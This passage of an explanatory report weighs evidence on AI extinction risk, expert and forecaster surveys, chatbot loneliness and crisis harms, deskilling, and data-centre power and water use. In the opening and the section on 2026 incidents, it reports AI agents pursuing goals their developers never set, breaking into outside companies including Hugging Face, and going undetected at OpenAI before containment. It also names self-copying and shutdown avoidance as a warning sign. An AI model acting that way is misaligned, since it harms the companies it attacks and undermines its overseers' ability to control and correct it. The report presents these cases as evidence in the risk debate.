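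The main difficulty is that safeguards only work if companies use them, and competition encourages companies to skip some. AI monitors could also share the weaknesses of the systems they watch. But OpenAI contained its agents and later paused some of its training, so correction hasn't failed yet.

### How disagreements multiply

Suppose one observer gives the four steps chances of 90%, 50%, 50% and 40%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these gives 9%. A second observer's estimates of 50%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.05%. Differences of at most a factor of five on each step therefore produce a 180-fold difference in the result.

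*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also splits the risk into steps, using numbers meant only as illustrations. This method is biased toward low estimates because people rarely give any step a probability near 100%, so each added step tends to make the argument look less likely.

Some disagreement comes from how people picture AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 111 AI experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as power. Experts who don't know this argument can hardly have rejected it, though it may still be wrong.

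### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. Factories had electric motors long before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs. If AI spreads at a similar pace, societies will have time to find its faults and fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor measures that make society more resilient, such as better computer security, over drastic limits on who may build AI.

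Scott Alexander and the group behind *AI 2027* replied that AI is already spreading abnormally. Doctors and programmers began to use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. An AI company can also use a new model for its own research immediately, without needing customers.

Driverless cars and radiology support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, at least where mistakes can kill and regulators are watching. Programming fits the reply better. But slow adoption offers little protection against an accident during development. The Hugging Face attack happened in a test, before any hospital or factory could have adopted the system.

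### What AI researchers say

The most quoted numbers come from AI Impacts' surveys. In 2023, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) answered. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not its risks. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

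In December 2024, about 10% of those invited replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. The median estimate had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

These figures cover disempowerment as well as extinction. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, described the result to TVW as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". But a researcher who expected AI to take permanent control and leave everyone alive could have given the same answer.

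The wording of the question also affects the estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that a randomly chosen group in the 2023 survey was asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median estimate was 10%, twice the figure for disasters from AI of any kind. Disasters from one cause can't be more likely than disasters from all causes combined, so differences of a few percentage points in these surveys mean very little.

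Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer the survey, and self-selection can have a large effect. In the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares studied, the median estimate was in the range of 40% to 60% before the talk began. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a good reason to think self-selection didn't drive its own median. In 2023, respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This eases the concern about bias but is less reassuring about expertise, because people who had hardly considered the question gave the same number as everyone else.

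O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for such probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are. They surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the answers they analysed came from about 4% of those invited.

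The two surveys hardly conflict, because someone can see a 10% chance of disaster in the distant future and still worry more about faked news this year. Similarly, 83% of AI Impacts' respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, while fewer than half were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

### Forecasters who argued and barely moved

AI researchers know how AI works but have no special record of predicting the future. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters, and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. The organisers' *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. AI specialists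 put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

Alexander, whose estimate had been 33%, admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that it was awkward to be so far from both groups. He suggested that participants considered AI the most likely cause of literal extinction because, unlike a virus, it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

Their record since then hasn't settled which group to trust. Both underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, the superforecasters by more. But the groups were about equally accurate across 38 questions that covered many subjects and had answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

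In 2023, the institute tested whether arguing for longer would help. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. They read, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The project later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

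The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain the gap. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned participants reasoned from what happened to other animals when humans arrived. Many of the concerned participants came through the project's funder, which had long supported work on AI risk, so their 20% isn't a typical expert's view.

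The two groups were closer on broader questions. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause severe harm, such as a population collapse or very low well-being, within the next thousand years.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
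| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse before 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse before 2100 | 0.12% |

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel for the chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's estimate is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI by then matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks. So even if AI becomes that capable, the median expert thinks it probably won't cause such a catastrophe.

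The public considers smaller disasters less likely than experts do. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the public gave 35%.

### What would have changed their minds

The 22 participants in the 2023 project also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides' views closer together. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, then called ARC Evals, that an AI system could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. Learning whether METR had found this would, on average, have narrowed the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 points. For both groups, another informative sign was whether people they respected would change their minds.

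METR hasn't announced such a finding. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had some of the necessary skills, but the incident didn't show that they could pay for their own computers, move there and survive a serious attempt to remove them.

AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction doubled between 2023 and 2024, and several well-known specialists became more alarmed in 2026. Most of those specialists were already worried, so a similar change among superforecasters would be more informative to a sceptic.

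### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and there is no well-tested theory like the one used to predict an asteroid's path. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and a forecaster's good record on elections is little evidence of skill at predicting very rare events.

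Simple arithmetic supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. Even if the first is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens (0.99^100), and the second forecaster will then look better. With human extinction, nobody could observe even one case and then score the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom must give them reasons they can examine, and "experts feel it is about 10%" isn't such a reason.

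AI Impacts answers that every policy relies on a guess about the future, even if nobody states that guess. A government that does nothing assumes that the danger is small. The surveys also disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously, and that result holds whether the true figure is 2% or 20%.

Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on the policy. Under the expected-loss rule, cheap precautions are worthwhile at almost any of the probabilities in the table. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project wrote that a 1% chance of most people dying should prompt the same response as a 25% chance. But whether a worldwide ban on advanced AI would be justified depends heavily on a probability that nobody can check.

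### What the incidents of 2026 add

The agents that broke into outside companies support the second step most directly. They pursued something their developers hadn't asked for, in a real network and without a script pushing them towards it. They only partly support the third step, because they could hack and coordinate but used computers their developers were paying for. The slow discovery at OpenAI supports the fourth step, but the later containment counts against it.

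The incidents don't show that AI will surpass people at most work, that an agent would keep pursuing a goal for years, or that any system could defeat people determined to switch it off. They also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that faults will show up early, while the damage is small enough to learn from.

Bayes' rule shows why the incidents didn't end the argument. If they were twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't (an invented factor), they would raise a concerned person's estimate from 20% to 33% and a sceptic's from 0.12% to 0.24%. Both would have responded correctly to the same news, but they would be further apart in percentage points.

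### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Albergotti makes a common complaint, that people who believe the gravest warnings will miss real risks. According to TVW, some sceptics add that fear of extinction could lead to rules that favour the largest companies. LeCun worries most that a few companies will control AI, and with it most of the information people see.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in three experiments published in 2025. They showed news headlines to a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic danger, others described immediate problems such as bias, and others described its benefits. Participants then rated how much various risks concerned them.

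The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had seen.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fearing one thing more means fearing another less. But it doesn't address all of the critics' concerns. Newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings, so one risk could still displace another there. People who read a few headlines for a study may also react differently from people who read them every day for a month.

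A test of that version would have to measure what institutions do. Warnings of extinction suddenly filled the news in September 2026, so researchers could compare how many hearings, articles and research grants addressed fraud, sexual deepfakes and jobs in the months before and after.

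## Reliance on chatbots, and the power and water that data centres use

Two of the more ordinary fears about AI are that people rely too much on chatbots and that data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models, use too much electricity and water. Unlike the fear of extinction, these fears would remain even if AI never improved again. Both harms depend mainly on how much people use AI, so chatbots' mistakes are little reason to dismiss them. A lonely person can become attached to a chatbot that makes simple counting mistakes, and a server uses power even when the chatbot's answer is wrong.

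Reliance covers two separate worries. Someone may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or may lose a skill by letting AI do the work.

### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first long experiments on chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. None of these assignments significantly affected loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The first version of the paper reported that voice chatbots seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, at least for moderate users, but the revised version reports no such effect.

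The most often quoted result is that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. The study also can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because everyone in it had one.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which half of 12,365 French adults held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the rest carried on as normal. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the others. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

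This is the best evidence so far that chatbots can cause loneliness, because the researchers decided who would use one. The article gives no effect sizes, though, and in a study this large they could be tiny. The smallest average difference that a two-group study of n people has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(4 / n)

in standard deviations, a unit for how much people's scores typically vary. With 12,365 people, that is 0.05. A shift of that size would make the average chatbot user lonelier than about 52% of the comparison group, when 50% would mean no effect at all.

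*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a smaller trial in which people either chatted with Replika, a popular AI companion, or played word games. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, lasted 21 days and showed no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. The trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in France, because a trial of 183 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.41 standard deviations or more.

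### Better than what?

Some studies find that chatbots reduce loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. The control group's loneliness also fell during the week, but on most days the chatbot users were less lonely after their session than the control group. A New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot also reported a fall in loneliness. Osmonbekov mentions no comparison group for the pilot, so some participants might have felt better without the chatbot.

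These results can be consistent with the French one. A chatbot may cheer someone up for an evening but, over a month, take up time they would have spent with friends.

Whether a chatbot is a good choice for a lonely person also depends on who else they could talk to. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and some wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal. A chatbot could therefore be a poor choice for a student, who has thousands of other students to talk to, but a reasonable one for a housebound widow who may have nobody.

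Longer studies find a link between chatbot use and loneliness but can't easily show what causes it. 404 Media reports on one that questioned more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, but only 439 answered again about a year later. Those who relied on the characters for company tended to report lower well-being, apparently because they saw less of other people. The researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically, but no correction can fully make up for losing 63% of the participants.

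The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, whose most common reasons for continuing to use them were fun and curiosity rather than a wish to replace friends.

### People in crisis

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even a tiny percentage of them is a large number of people.

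| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that small changes in its method could change the figures a lot. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce a figure of 0.1% even if nobody were in danger.

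These figures don't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. In 2022, about 1.5% of US adults said they had made a suicide plan in the previous year. If each of them had a plan for five weeks, about 0.14% of adults would have had one in any given week, which is close to OpenAI's figure for its users. The comparison is rough because most ChatGPT users live outside the United States and many people in crisis wouldn't tell a chatbot.

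The figures do show how much depends on ChatGPT's replies. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI rated 91% of the updated GPT-5's replies as acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. Ordinary conversations are easier, so the real failure rate should be well below 9%. But if ChatGPT gave a bad reply to even 1% of the 1.2 million people, it would affect 12,000 people a week. OpenAI wrote the standard and reported the results itself, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

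Chatbots may also save lives. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said, without being asked, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. They could be right, but nobody can know what they would have done without Replika.

### The lawsuits over suicides

In 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The company denied responsibility and blamed his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. More families sued that November.

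The cases multiplied in 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October. Many of the states' claims resemble earlier ones against Meta over social media, and one private suit concerns data collection, so the total is not a count of deaths. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed another of the private suits for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, accusing OpenAI of negligence.

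The main legal question, whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible for the deaths, was still open on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were in a San Francisco court to find out. Character.AI and Google had agreed in January to settle several families' suits, so the question of responsibility was not decided in those cases either.

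ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some people who die by suicide will have used it whether or not it affected them. The families have better evidence than this coincidence, because chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote to a particular person in the days before a death. A court can use those logs to decide whether the company was negligent towards that person, but it won't find out how often such deaths happen or whether chatbots cause more of them than they prevent. Researchers could get closer to an answer if companies gave them confidential access to logs to compare with death records.

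Death is irreversible, and better replies cost little, so the case for precautions here doesn't depend on first settling those numbers.

### Loss of skill at school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested AI on nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students in maths lessons. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another had a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and a third had no AI. Afterwards, everyone took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results, relative to the third group:

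| | Practice problems solved | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hints only | 127% more | About the same |

The results on the practice problems alone would have made both chatbots look very successful. The researchers suspect that students relied too heavily on the ordinary chatbot. The hints largely prevented the harm.

The model also made many mistakes, and some students may have learned wrong methods from it. A more accurate model would remove that problem, but copying a correct solution gives students no more practice than copying a wrong one, and they might copy more because they would have less reason to stop.

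In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar result in adults. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. People who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code.

Both experiments were short, but a larger study suggests the effect can last. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could answer for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. Other things also changed for students in those years, so this study is weaker evidence than the Turkish experiment that AI was the cause.

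AI can also teach well. In a 2025 trial with 194 students in a Harvard physics course, those who studied at home with a specially designed AI tutor learned about twice as much as those in a lively class taught by good instructors. The design of the tool seems to matter more than whether it uses AI, so schools can reduce the harm fairly cheaply by choosing well-designed tools. This helps less with homework, because students can still use an ordinary chatbot.

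### Loss of skill among doctors

Trained professionals can lose skills as well. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after its introduction, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

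If AI caused the whole drop, the harm would be serious, because a missed growth can become a fatal cancer. But nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away.

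| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards they still seemed to do better than at the start, but the difference disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors who had found growths least often at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The experienced doctors neither gained from AI nor got measurably worse after using it.

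The Norwegian result weakens the Polish one but does not refute it. In Poland, exposure to AI lowered the odds of finding a growth by 31%, with a 95% range from 11% to 47%. For Norway's experienced doctors, the odds fell by 7%, with a 95% range from a 24% drop to a 12% rise. The Norwegian data therefore make a drop as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but a drop of about 15% would fit both studies. The studies also counted different kinds of growth.

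### An essay study with brain recordings

The most alarming headlines about AI and thinking came from a small 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. The researchers called the long-term harm "cognitive debt".

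Weaker brain connections while using ChatGPT aren't evidence of damage, since a person who lets it write is doing less of the work, just as someone with a calculator does less arithmetic. To show a lasting effect, the researchers had to test people after they stopped using it. Some participants switched conditions in a final session, but only 18 people took part, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also criticise its analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in its reported results and a lack of openness about its methods. The Turkish experiment deserves much more weight because it had far more people and measured what they could do.

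Losing a skill matters more if people will still need it. Few people regret being slow at long division. But a doctor whose AI system breaks down, or an accountant who has to check an AI's work, needs the skill that AI might have weakened. People can usually relearn a skill, but someone who never learned it may not notice what they are missing.

### Does each question waste a bottle of water?

In 2024, the Washington Post and researchers at the University of California, Riverside estimated that GPT-4 used 519 millilitres of water, slightly more than a standard bottle, to write a 100-word email. Many people have since made similar claims about every question to a chatbot.

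Google later measured its own Gemini chatbot. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops, and 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave similar numbers for ChatGPT in June 2025 but published no method.

Suppose a heavy user sends 100 prompts a day, or 36,500 a year:

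36,500 × 0.24 watt-hours ≈ 8.8 kilowatt-hours

36,500 × 0.26 millilitres ≈ 9.5 litres

| | Heavy user's year | Average US household's year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 8.8 kWh | About 10,500 kWh | 0.08% |
| Water | 9.5 litres | About 410,000 litres | 0.002% |

The electricity would run the house for about seven hours. The water is about as much as an ordinary American shower uses in one minute.

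Google's figures probably understate the effect of its chatbot on the environment. They leave out the water that power stations use, which the 2024 estimate included, and the energy used to train the model. They are also medians, so they don't show how much the most demanding prompts use, and the emissions figure of 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide per prompt is lower because it accounts for the clean electricity Google buys. But the conclusion holds even at 519 millilitres per prompt, since the heavy user's year would then take about 19,000 litres, less than 5% of the household's water.

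An AI agent that works for hours could use much more electricity. If each of the 100 daily requests used 100 times as much as Google's median prompt, the year's total would be about 880 kilowatt-hours, or 8% of the household's use. The household would notice that on its bill, but few people use AI that much.

A person who gives up chatbots to save water therefore achieves almost nothing. A slightly shorter shower once a year would save as much.

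### Total demand and electricity bills

The stronger concern is how much electricity data centres use as a whole. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that they had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity use. It expected this to rise to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3% of the total. Its scenarios for 2035 ranged from 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, so the agency was very unsure how fast demand would grow.

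These totals cover everything data centres do, including email, video streaming and banking. In mid-2025, people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, that comes to 0.22 terawatt-hours a year, about 0.05% of the IEA's total. Typed questions to chatbots are therefore a small part of the demand, and most of AI's share must come from other work, such as training models, making video and running AI inside other products.

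The Jevons paradox can apply to electricity as well as jobs. Google reports that emissions per prompt fell 44-fold in a year, mostly because each prompt used less energy, but total electricity use can still rise if people and agents send enough extra prompts.

A global share of 1.5% also hides large local differences. In Ireland, data centres used more than a fifth of metered electricity in 2024.

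Data centres can raise or lower other people's electricity bills. Suppose a power grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents of those costs. If a data centre buys another billion kilowatt-hours and the grid has room to spare, that share falls to 9.1 cents. If the grid needs new power stations and lines that cost $300 million a year, it rises to 11.8 cents, unless regulators make the data centre pay for them.

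Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, US states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price rises. But PJM, a grid operator that serves about 67 million people in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., was running out of spare capacity. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. For the year from June 2025, these payments came to $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the total to existing and expected data centres.

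PJM's market monitor estimated how much data centres added to the cost of the auction by working out what it would have cost without them. The estimate comes to about $140 for each person in the region, though businesses pay part of it. It is uncertain because some of the data centres in the forecast may never open, and PJM had also changed its rules and lost old power stations. But even half that amount would be a real cost to people who may never use a chatbot.

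### Google and the water in The Dalles

Google has several data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 16,000 people. In 2021, they used 355 million gallons of water, more than a quarter of all the water the city supplied. That would be enough for about 3,200 American households, at a typical 300 gallons a day each.

A company can use a quarter of a city's water even if each prompt takes only five drops, because a data centre serves people all over the world but draws its water from one place. The local total matters most where water is scarce in summer, when cooling needs are highest.

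The figures predate ChatGPT, so generative AI didn't cause this demand. The Dalles shows how a cluster of data centres can affect a small water system, and AI gives companies a reason to build more data centres. Google also agreed to pay for improvements to the city's water supply, so its use of a quarter of the water doesn't mean that residents went without.

Residents had trouble finding any of this out because the city treated Google's water use as a trade secret and went to court to keep the figures from a newspaper, *The Oregonian*. The city released them after a 13-month legal fight. A town deciding on a new data centre should ask how much water it is expected to use on the hottest days, where the water would come from, and who would pay for new pipes. It should also ask how the company plans to cool its computers, because systems that use less water often use more electricity.
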